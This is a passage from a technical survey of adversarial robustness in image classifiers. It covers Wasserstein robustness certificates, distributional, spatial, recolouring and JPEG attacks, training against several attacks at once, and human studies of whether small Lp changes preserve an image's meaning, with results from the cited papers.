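The guarantee follows from the duality formula in a few lines. An attacker within the budget $\rho$ pays a penalty of at most $\gamma\rho$, so the average loss can exceed the penalized score by no more than that. The penalized score is in turn no higher than the average of $\phi_\gamma$. Therefore, for every budget $\rho$ and every price $\gamma$,

$$\max_{P:\,W_c(P,\mathcal{D}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[L] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi_\gamma].$$

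Suppose the penalty $\gamma$ is 2, the search moves the images by an average squared distance of 0.04, and their average loss after the move is 0.30. The average of $\phi_\gamma$ is then $0.30 - 2 \times 0.04 = 0.22$. For a budget of 0.04, the certificate is $2 \times 0.04 + 0.22 = 0.30$. This equals the loss the search reached, so the bound cannot be improved at that budget. For a budget of 0.10, the certificate is $2 \times 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.42$, which is valid but may be higher than the loss any attacker could cause.

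The certificate limits the average loss but does not identify which images are safe. It also limits the error rate, because a network that misclassifies an image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.693. An average loss of 0.30 therefore means an error rate of at most $0.30/0.693 \approx 43\%$.

The certificate also covers attackers who face a limit on each image. If no image moves by more than $\varepsilon$ in L2, the average squared distance is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the certificate for $\rho = \varepsilon^2$ applies. It may be loose for these attackers, because it also allows for attackers who move some images by more than $\varepsilon$ while keeping the average squared distance within $\varepsilon^2$.

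The inequality holds as it stands for a fixed set of test images. To extend it to new images from the same source, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples but grows with the complexity of the network. They acknowledge that this term may be too large to be useful where security is critical, and they omit it from their plots of the certificate. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) is a more recent study of such error terms.

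### Why only small changes

The certificate requires the true maximum $\phi_\gamma$ for each image. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed $\phi_\gamma$ is too small and the supposed upper bound may be false. A large penalty $\gamma$ prevents this, but it also keeps the changes to the images small. Covering larger changes requires a smaller $\gamma$, and below a certain value the penalized loss may have several peaks.

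On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.04 times the average L2 length of an image, or about 0.37. The penalized loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so even this run did not quite meet the theory's conditions. At half that weight, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and they write that the method then becomes a heuristic like any other.

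At the higher penalty, the Wasserstein-trained network and the adversarially trained networks it was compared with all reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Under projected gradient descent attacks with L2 and L-infinity limits, it made fewer errors than networks trained against L2 attacks of matching size. Compared with networks trained against L-infinity attacks, it performed about equally well when training budgets were small. With larger budgets, it did better against small attacks but worse against large ones, especially under L-infinity.

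A small artificial dataset illustrates the role of smoothness. The points lie in a plane, and their class depends only on their distance from the centre, so the ideal boundary is a circle. The ELU network learned an evenly round boundary. A ReLU network, for which the guarantee does not hold, learned a lopsided boundary from the same training.

Sinha and colleagues also applied the penalty to a control task, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. During training, the adversary could alter the state that followed each action, subject to the penalty. With a pole twice as heavy, the robust program lasted 334.0 steps on average and the ordinary one 150.1. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 398.5 and 189.8. Both programs lasted almost the full 400 steps in the original environment. The ground cost here compares physical states, so human vision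 is not relevant.

### Attacking within a set budget

With a fixed price, a developer cannot choose the budget in advance. Bai and colleagues instead estimate how much the worst-case loss rises for a small budget $\delta$. For order 2 and the L-infinity distance, the estimate is

$$V(\delta) \approx V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon, \qquad \Upsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1^2},$$

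where $V(\delta)$ is the worst average loss within the budget and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries. The corresponding attack moves every value of an image in the direction of its gradient's sign, by

$$\delta \cdot \frac{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1}{\Upsilon}.$$

Images whose loss rises steeply move further. If two images have gradient sizes of 1 and 7, then $\Upsilon = 5$. With a budget of 8/255, one moves by 1.6/255 and the other by 11.2/255, and the root-mean-square of these distances is 8/255. When the Wasserstein order is infinite, the factor disappears, every image moves by the same amount, and the attack becomes the sign-gradient step. Repeating the step with a projection onto the Wasserstein ball gives a distributional version of projected gradient descent.

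The loss function matters more here than in a per-image attack. An attacker with a shared budget should use none of it on images the network already misclassifies, but cross-entropy still rewards perturbing them further. Bai and colleagues use a loss that becomes flat once an image is misclassified.

They tested leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, which attacks each image separately, and 45.46% under the order-2 distributional attack. For an L2 budget of 0.5, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%. With cross-entropy as the loss, the L-infinity version of the distributional attack was less effective than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy at 61.32%, even though it has more freedom in how it perturbs the images.

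These drops show that the networks often fail just outside the radius on which researchers rank them. They don't show that AutoAttack missed changes within its 8/255 limit, because the distributional attacker may move some images much further.

Bai and colleagues also derive a lower estimate of robust accuracy that needs no iterative attack. For a batch of 100 images on a small network, computing it together with an upper estimate took about half a second, compared with 197 seconds for AutoAttack. But the formula is exact only as the perturbation budget approaches zero. At the standard radius of 8/255, the lower estimate for some networks was higher than the accuracy AutoAttack measured, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound at that radius.

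### Fine-tuning against distributional attacks

In a follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) used the attack for training. They adapted TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes the loss on clean images plus a penalty for changes in the network's output under attack. The attack step depends on $\Upsilon$, an average over the whole training set that changes with every update of the network. To limit computation, they estimated $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the images and used the estimate to give each batch its own budget.

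They fine-tuned five robust networks from RobustBench for up to 20 passes through the original CIFAR-10 training data. The table shows percent accuracy before and after fine-tuning, for the best of the settings they tried. Both attacks used an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 steps.

| Data behind the original network | Clean | Per-image attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (the original TRADES network) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
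| CIFAR-10 only (a 2024 network) | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 20 million synthetic images, longer training | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy under the distributional attack rose for all five networks. The two trained on CIFAR-10 alone also became more accurate under the per-image attack, while the other three became less accurate. Bai and colleagues suggest that avoiding this drop might require training from scratch against both attacks at once, which would take much more computation.

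All the attacked accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy from a single 20-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. The method also lacks a certificate like that of Sinha and colleagues, because the first-order estimate gives no proof at a fixed budget.

### SSIM and PieAPP as ground costs

The duality formula holds for any continuous ground cost, so a perceptual measure can replace squared L2. In *Human Imperceptible Attacks and Applications to Improve Fairness*, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ and PieAPP, a neural network trained to predict which of two distorted images people will find closer to a reference.

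The SSIM attack takes a single step, found by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the inverse of the cost's matrix of second derivatives. This steers the change away from directions in which SSIM falls quickly. The matrix has about 615,000 entries for a 28 by 28 digit but would have about 72 billion for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, so the attack was used only on MNIST. In the paper's examples, the digits keep their shape, while an L2 step of the same length makes them hard to recognize.

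For photographs, Hua and colleagues used PieAPP and gradient ascent, stopping as soon as the network misclassified the image. The attack fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on every photograph it had classified correctly. They then measured visibility with two other distances, LPIPS and DISTS, which compare how a neural network responds to the original and altered images. On a scale multiplied by 1,000, the PieAPP attack scored 7.30 on LPIPS and 8.17 on DISTS. A plain L2 attack with the same stopping rule scored 7.82 and 8.77, only about 7% higher. Hua and colleagues describe the two sets of images as similar in visual quality, but they considered it too expensive to have people judge every pair.

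The guarantee for small changes also no longer applies with these transport costs. The proof that the search for the worst image is easy requires a cost that curves upwards everywhere, as squared L2 does. $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ doesn't, and it never exceeds 2, so with a penalty weight of 1 an attacker gains from any image that raises the loss by more than 2. PieAPP is a neural network, and nothing ensures that it curves this way. The duality formula still holds for both costs, but gradient ascent may miss the worst image.

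Hua and colleagues trained classifiers with the PieAPP attack and measured how strongly accuracy depended on the income of the country where a photograph was taken. The original network was significantly more accurate on photographs from richer countries. They trained 50 models with PieAPP and 50 with projected gradient descent. Accuracy depended less on income with PieAPP ($p = 0.0002$), and average clean accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 79.7% for projected gradient descent and 87.5% for the original network. In a later version under the same title, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2022) added a comparison with an attack based on colour differences and again found that accuracy depended less on income with PieAPP. Both versions concentrate on fairness and do not report in the main text how accurate the trained models are under attack, so they leave open whether a perceptual ground cost makes a classifier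 more robust.

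## Which simple changes get past a model trained under one distance?

Training under an L-infinity limit prepares a network only for changes that keep every colour value close to the original. Rotating a photograph slightly, warping its contours, tinting it or compressing the file can move many values far past that limit, although a person may hardly notice. Such changes often fool the network. Developers can add them to the training, but the network remains vulnerable to attacks they did not include.

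### Shifting a sharp edge

Take a 32 by 32 picture whose left half is black and whose right half is white, and shift it one pixel to the right. Around the edge, each row changes as follows:

$$(\dots, 0, 0, 1, 1, \dots) \;\rightarrow\; (\dots, 0, 0, 0, 1, \dots)$$

One pixel in each row changes from white to black, so the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible value and about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. Across 32 rows and three colour channels, 96 values change by 1, so the L2 distance is $\sqrt{96} \approx 9.8$, about 20 times the usual radius of 0.5.

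Shifting this picture by a fraction $s$ of a pixel blends black and white at the edge, which gives an L-infinity distance of $s$. The usual radii therefore allow a shift of about 0.03 pixels under L-infinity and 0.05 pixels under L2. Rotating the picture by one degree around its centre also moves the top of the edge sideways by about 0.27 pixels, more than eight times what the L-infinity limit allows.

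A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. An L-infinity radius of 1 would include the one-pixel shift, but it would also include every other picture.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested how far rotations and shifts alone can lower a classifier's accuracy. Their attacker turns an image by an angle $\theta$ of up to 30° and then shifts it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is three pixels for CIFAR-10. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

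$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker controls only three numbers, so it can try a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the accuracy when the grid search picks the worst change for each image.

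| Training | Unchanged images | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 80.2 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 21.0 | 6.0 |
| With random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 79.0 | 76.3 | 58.9 |
| On the worst of ten random changes | 91.3 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 69.2 |

Training against L-infinity attacks hardly helped on CIFAR-10 and did harm on MNIST. Under the worst shift of up to three pixels, an ordinary MNIST network had 89.8% accuracy, while an L-infinity-trained one had 34.1%.

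Following the gradient is a poor way to find these changes. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy only to 62.7%, while trying ten random changes and keeping the worst lowered it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck.

Random examples are much more useful in training here than they are against pixel noise, because only three numbers describe each rotation and shift, but how much they help depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, training with random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under the grid search only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised it to 52.8%, but takes about six times as long as ordinary training. When the network also classified several randomly moved copies of each image and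 took a majority vote, accuracy under attack rose to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

These rotations are small, but people would certainly notice a 30° turn, so the results concern visible changes that preserve the label. Most of the attacker's success depended on rotation. Rotating an image also leaves black corners and cuts off parts of the picture, either of which could confuse a network. Engstrom and colleagues checked for the effect of lost content by placing the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

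### Smooth local warping

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents StAdv, an attack that moves each part of the picture by a slightly different amount. It gives every pixel $p$ of the new image an arrow $(\Delta u^{(p)}, \Delta v^{(p)})$ that points to a place in the original, and copies the colour from there. If the arrow ends between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest ones, giving closer ones more weight.

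Suppose the arrow is a quarter of a pixel long and points to the right. The pixel's new value is then 75% of its old value plus 25% of its right-hand neighbour's. If the two pixels have values 0.50 and 0.52, the result changes by 0.005, or just over one brightness step out of 255. If they are black and white, it changes by 0.25, or about 64 steps. The same gentle warp therefore causes a very small L-infinity change in a smooth area, but a change eight times the limit at a sharp edge.

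To keep the warp smooth, StAdv minimizes a loss that rewards misclassification plus $\tau$ times a penalty on differences between neighbouring arrows:

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{\big(\Delta u^{(p)} - \Delta u^{(q)}\big)^2 + \big(\Delta v^{(p)} - \Delta v^{(q)}\big)^2},$$

where $\mathcal{N}(p)$ contains the neighbours of $p$. If the whole picture shifts by the same amount, all arrows are equal and the penalty is zero.

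StAdv reached its chosen target class for 99.56% of images on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 98.84% on another. Xiao and colleagues then tested versions of these networks trained against L-infinity attacks with a radius of 8/255. StAdv succeeded 49.19% and 31.6% of the time, compared with 21.4% and 13.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the pixel attacks had a fixed limit, whereas StAdv had only a penalty for strong warping.

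People found the warped images realistic. In 2,740 trials, 93 online participants saw an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the warped image 47.01% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell which was real. Because the question was about realism, participants could have noticed a difference between the two images and still found both convincing. The images were photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, so the result doesn't directly apply to the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

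*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes later warping methods, including *ADef*, which deforms the image in repeated steps, and another that distorts pixel positions and values together.

### Consistent recolouring

Photographs of the same object under different lamps have different colours, but people easily recognise it in both. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack on this kind of change. ReColorAdv chooses a single function $f$ and applies it to the colour of every pixel:

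$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\rightarrow\; (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

The attack changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way, so a plain red car may become a slightly different red but can't become speckled. It sets new colours for a grid of reference colours and interpolates between them. It limits how far each colour may move and penalises moving similar colours in different directions.

Because the change is uniform, Laidlaw and Feizi allowed each red, green and blue value to move by up to 0.1 (about 25/255), which is three times the usual L-infinity radius. They judged the results almost indistinguishable from the originals. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by 0.1, the L2 distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$, eleven times the usual L2 radius.

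The attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 5.9% when its limits applied to red, green and blue values, and to 3.0% when they applied in CIELUV, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In one example, the red, green and blue version produced bright green patches, while the CIELUV version looked more natural. Converting all images to greyscale did not help, because the attack could still change their brightness. It lowered a greyscale network's accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%.

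An attacker can also recolour an image and then add noise. Suppose two grey pixels have values 0.5 and 0.8. Darkening both by 10% gives 0.45 and 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first gives 0.48 and 0.72. Noise of at most 0.03 could not have changed the second pixel by 0.08, and no single darkening factor could have produced both values. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that the combination nearly always allows images that neither method allows alone. When they combined recolouring, StAdv and L-infinity noise of 8/255, a network they had trained against the same combination was only 3.6% accurate.

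### Changes to JPEG coefficients

JPEG compression represents each 8-by-8 block of pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely chequered, and stores a coefficient for the strength of each. It saves space by rounding these coefficients, most coarsely for the fine patterns because people see those least well.

Even this ordinary rounding can exceed an L-infinity limit. With the JPEG standard's example table, an encoder rounds the brightness coefficient of the finest pattern to a multiple of 99, which can change it by up to 49.5. A change that large moves some pixels in the block by about 12 brightness steps, more than the usual limit of 8. Rounding errors in several coefficients can add up to a larger change.

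Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used this representation in a JPEG attack, which searches for harmful changes in the coefficients rather than the pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues later ran it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They set each attack's limit so that people noticed the changes about equally often. A network trained against L-infinity attacks was 55.7% accurate under L-infinity but 10.8% under the JPEG attack. A network trained against the JPEG attack was 74.8% accurate under that attack, but 13.7% under L-infinity and 1.8% under L2.

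The L2-trained network was an exception, with 56.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 41.0% under the L2 attack. One likely reason is that splitting a block into wave patterns preserves L2 distances, so a small total change in the coefficients is also a small L2 change in the pixels.

### Networks trained on one attack and tested on others

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the fullest of these cross-tests on CIFAR-10. They trained the same kind of network against one attack at a time and tested each network under all of them. Union accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every attack tested. The table gives percentages for an L-infinity radius of 8/255, an L2 radius of 1, and the original settings of StAdv and ReColorAdv.

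| Trained against | Unchanged images | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

Robustness to one attack is a poor guide to robustness to another, and transfer between two attacks can be unequal. The L-infinity network resisted recolouring even better than the attack it was trained on, although recolouring can move values well beyond 8/255. The recolouring network almost completely failed under L-infinity. Warping (StAdv) has the least in common with the other three attacks. A network trained on it had 0.1% accuracy under L-infinity, and the L-infinity network had 4.8% under StAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi had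 seen a similar pattern and suggested that it arises because noise and recolouring both change pixels in place, while StAdv moves features from one pixel to another.

These networks date from 2020, and L-infinity scores have risen a lot since then. One network that Bai, He and colleagues used in 2025 scored about 71% under a 20-step L-infinity attack before they fine-tuned it. That figure doesn't cover warping or recolouring.

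### Training on several attacks at once

The natural reply is to train on all the attacks. This resembles group DRO with attack types as groups, and the list is short enough for a developer to train a dedicated network for each type. Let $\ell_k(x, y)$ be the highest loss that attack type $k$ can cause on an image $x$ with label $y$. With $n$ types, group DRO would minimize

$$\max_k \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_k(x, y)\big].$$

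Researchers have mostly used three other schemes:

- The random scheme picks one attack type at each training step.
- The average scheme runs every attack on every image and minimizes $\mathbb{E}\big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \ell_k(x, y)\big]$.
- The maximum scheme runs every attack and trains only on the most harmful result for each image, which minimizes $\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \ell_k(x, y)\big]$.

The maximum scheme is stricter than group DRO because the attacker may choose a different type for each image. Suppose noise causes losses of 1.0 and 0.2 on two images, and warping causes 0.2 and 1.0. Each type has an average loss of 0.6, so group DRO would use 0.6. The maximum scheme takes the higher loss on each image, which gives an average of 1.0. This scheme is ordinary adversarial training on the union of the separate attacks' perturbation sets.

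Tramèr and Boneh introduced the average and maximum schemes in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019). On CIFAR-10, they combined L-infinity noise of up to 4/255 with the rotations and shifts of Engstrom and colleagues. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Training | L-infinity | Rotation and shift | Both attacks (union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
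| Rotation and shift only | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Average scheme | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| Maximum scheme | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

Both schemes protect against both attacks, but neither matches the dedicated networks. The maximum scheme has slightly higher union accuracy, but it falls 7.3 percentage points short of the dedicated network under rotations and shifts, while the average scheme's largest shortfall is 4.3 points. Which scheme is better depends on what one wants to minimize, a choice that Słowik and Bottou express with calibration constants.

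### Why the attacks compete

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that in some simple problems no training method can avoid this kind of trade-off. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong input equals the label most of the time, and $d$ faint inputs each follow a bell curve with average $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose there are 10,000 faint inputs and $\eta = 0.02$. Each alone barely helps predict the label, but their sum averages 200 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time. A classifier can therefore rely on the strong input or on the sum of the faint ones.

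An L-infinity attacker who can move each input by up to 0.04 can shift the average of every faint input from 0.02 to −0.02, which reverses the sum but barely affects the strong input. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong input from 1 to −1 but can change the sum by at most 2, which is too little to reverse it.

No classifier can be safe from both the L-infinity and L1 attacks. After the L-infinity attack, an example with label $+1$ has a strong input that usually points to $+1$ and faint inputs that point to $-1$. An example with label $-1$ follows the same distribution after the L1 attack flips its strong input. A classifier that gets more of one kind right must therefore get more of the other kind wrong. Averaged over both attacks, the error is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

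A second theorem gives almost the same result for L-infinity noise and a simplified form of rotation and shift that moves the strong input in among the faint ones. Real photographs are far more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the theorems apply to them. In their experiments, networks trained on several attacks were usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than networks dedicated to a single attack, a much smaller drop than in the example.

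### Masked gradients on MNIST

The result was much worse for handwritten digits. Tramèr and Boneh trained a separate MNIST network against each attack, and these networks kept 91.1% accuracy under L-infinity, 78.5% under L1 and 71.8% under L2. Training a single network on all three attacks gave a union accuracy of 52.4% with the maximum scheme and 49.9% with the average scheme.

Part of the reason is that the training attacks stopped working. Most pixels in MNIST are black, with value 0, and an L-infinity attacker can raise them to at most 0.3. The network learned filters that output zero for any pixel below this threshold:

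$$z = \max\big(0,\; \alpha(x - 0.3)\big), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a single black pixel to 0.9, which activates the filter. But the slope of $z$ is zero below 0.3, so the gradient at a black pixel gives no indication that raising it would help the attack. The L1 and L2 attacks therefore found few failures for training to correct, and the network looked robust. Attacks that test changes without using gradients exposed the weakness.

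Tramèr and Boneh conclude that even training against strong gradient attacks can produce a network that masks its gradients instead of resisting the changes. Training on gradient-free attacks might prevent this, but those attacks are much slower.

### Combining the attacks at every step

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, kept the goal of the maximum scheme but changed how the attack searches. The maximum scheme runs a complete L-infinity attack, a complete L2 attack and a complete L1 attack, and compares only the final images. Their method, multi steepest descent, compares them after every step:

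1. From the current image, take one step of each attack type.
2. Project each result back into the perturbation set of its own type.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

The search can begin with an L2 step and switch to an L1 step if that raises the loss more. The final image is still within at least one of the three limits.

On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, the new method raised union accuracy to 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the average scheme and 34.9% for the maximum scheme. On MNIST, it reached 58.4%, compared with 34.9% for the average scheme and 42.1% for the maximum scheme. The average scheme did better than the maximum scheme on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST, which suggests that neither reliably finds the best compromise. Both were also hard to tune. Only 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for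 the maximum scheme on MNIST gave a union accuracy above 40%, whereas about 40% of the runs with the new method exceeded 50%.

The same experiments show that a dedicated network is not always a good standard for calibration. The CIFAR-10 network trained only against L1 kept 7.9% accuracy under L1 attacks, because gradient-free attacks defeated it, while the network trained on all three types kept 53.0%. A developer who measured regret against the dedicated network would have set the calibration constant far too leniently.

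### Attacks outside the list

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the three basic schemes to L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv together. They also tested the networks against an attack that none had trained on. This attack limits the LPIPS distance, which compares two images' activations inside a neural network. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Scheme | Unchanged images | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of the four | LPIPS attack |
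|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| Maximum | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |

The maximum scheme has by far the highest union accuracy of the three, but its accuracy under L-infinity is 25.7%, about half that of the network trained on L-infinity alone. The random scheme optimizes the same average loss as the average scheme in the long run, yet did much worse. It is also the only scheme whose compute doesn't grow with the number of attacks, and the only one that was practical for Laidlaw and colleagues to run on ImageNet-100, where its union accuracy was 0.9%.

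The LPIPS attack reduced the maximum scheme's accuracy to 1.1%, and a weaker attack under the same LPIPS limit reduced it to 8.6%. How serious these drops are depends on whether people would overlook the changes that LPIPS allows. Training under an LPIPS limit gave a higher union accuracy than any of the three schemes, even though it used none of the four attacks.

An attacker can lower a model's accuracy further by combining types of change the model was trained against. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split its budget between two types, for example by using half the allowed rotation and shift and half the allowed noise. The maximum-scheme network's accuracy fell from 65.7% under the union of the two attacks to 56.0% under the mixtures on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

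Mixing L-infinity and L1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Against a linear classifier, mixing would give the attacker no advantage. If one type of noise can lower the classifier's score by at most 4 and the other by at most 6, an equal mixture can lower it by at most $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5$, which is less than the 6 possible with the stronger type alone. A rotation isn't added to the image as noise is, so this limit doesn't apply, and a small rotation can make the noise more harmful.

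### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Some benchmarks test networks only on attacks that the developers did not use in training. Kang and colleagues proposed the first version of one such benchmark, ImageNet-UA, in 2019 and designed four new attacks for it. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, and argued that L-infinity scores alone are too narrow a measure of robustness.

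Laidlaw and colleagues used a simpler measure in their CIFAR-10 tests, the average accuracy over the attacks each network wasn't trained on, including the stronger of the two LPIPS attacks. The network trained on L2 averaged 25.3%, compared with 19.6% for L-infinity, 3.1% for ReColorAdv and 1.4% for StAdv. These averages depend heavily on which attacks are in the test. Most of the L-infinity network's average, for example, comes from its 54.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv.

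Larger collections of attacks reduce this dependence but take a lot of computation to run. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes a benchmark with 18 attacks whose developers evaluated networks on only eight, at three strengths each, to limit the computation needed on ImageNet. The paper also notes that little theory exists to predict which new attacks a defence will withstand. One argument is that a training penalty that keeps a network's output from changing quickly as the image changes should make it more robust to unforeseen attacks. Strengthening the penalty did improve robustness to such attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy.

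Most of this research concerns changes that people can't see. *Position* argues that classifiers should also withstand visible ones, such as simulated weather or a conspicuous patch stuck onto the image. A perceptual distance helps little with these, because they are easy to see but don't change the label.

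## Can an image stay within the distance and still change its meaning?

A perturbation set can also contain images that people label differently from the original. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and faint changes to every pixel can turn a small photograph of a horse into an image that people no longer call a horse. A classifier that keeps its original answer on such an image counts as robust, although the answer is now wrong.

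### Closeness as a necessary and a sufficient condition

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small $L_p$ distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. It is necessary if every image that looks like the original is within a small radius of it, and sufficient if every image within that radius looks like the original.

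They used two slightly rotated and shifted photographs from Engstrom and colleagues to test whether a small distance is necessary for images to look alike. In each photograph, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.8, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87. Both still looked much like the originals, so a small distance isn't necessary.

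To test sufficiency, they ran three online studies, one for each distance, with 399 participants from the United States. Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three sets:

- unaltered test images
- adversarial examples that fool a network but were not designed to mislead people
- images at a similar distance from the originals, designed to mislead both the network and people

Different people labelled the original and changed images, so nobody compared the two versions. If the groups disagree about the label, the two images must look different. If they agree, the images are probably similar, but participants might still have noticed the change if they had seen both.

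In the L0 study, the attack by Papernot and colleagues fooled a robust network on 68 of 75 MNIST digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. A member of the research team then edited the same 75 digits by hand, watching the network's output and changing as few pixels as possible. These edits altered 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784.

The other two studies each used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and a gradient attack on another robust network. Sharif and colleagues steered the attack towards images with a high SSIM to make the adversarial examples, and towards images with a low SSIM at the same distance to make the misleading ones. The table shows how often participants chose the original label.

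| Distance and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered images | Adversarial examples | Images designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Participants' confidence in the hand-edited digits averaged 4.19 out of 5, so most of them clearly saw a different digit. For the misleading photographs, the average was about 3, which suggests that many of them were hard to recognise.

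The CIFAR-10 limits are much larger than the usual ones. The L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the standard 0.5, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the standard 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 themselves because they found no published limit for imperceptible L2 changes. They found that the limits would have allowed images that mislead people. They acknowledge that a lower limit might exclude such images, though an attack might then find no adversarial examples either. They also stress that earlier adversarial examples may well have been imperceptible.

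### What the study found about SSIM

Słowik and Bottou write that Sharif and colleagues show how the $L_p$ norms and SSIM "fail to model perceptual similarity and still get fooled by simple adversarial examples". The study by Sharif and colleagues supports this for the norms, at the distances they tested. For SSIM, they give only a few example images, which no participants rated.

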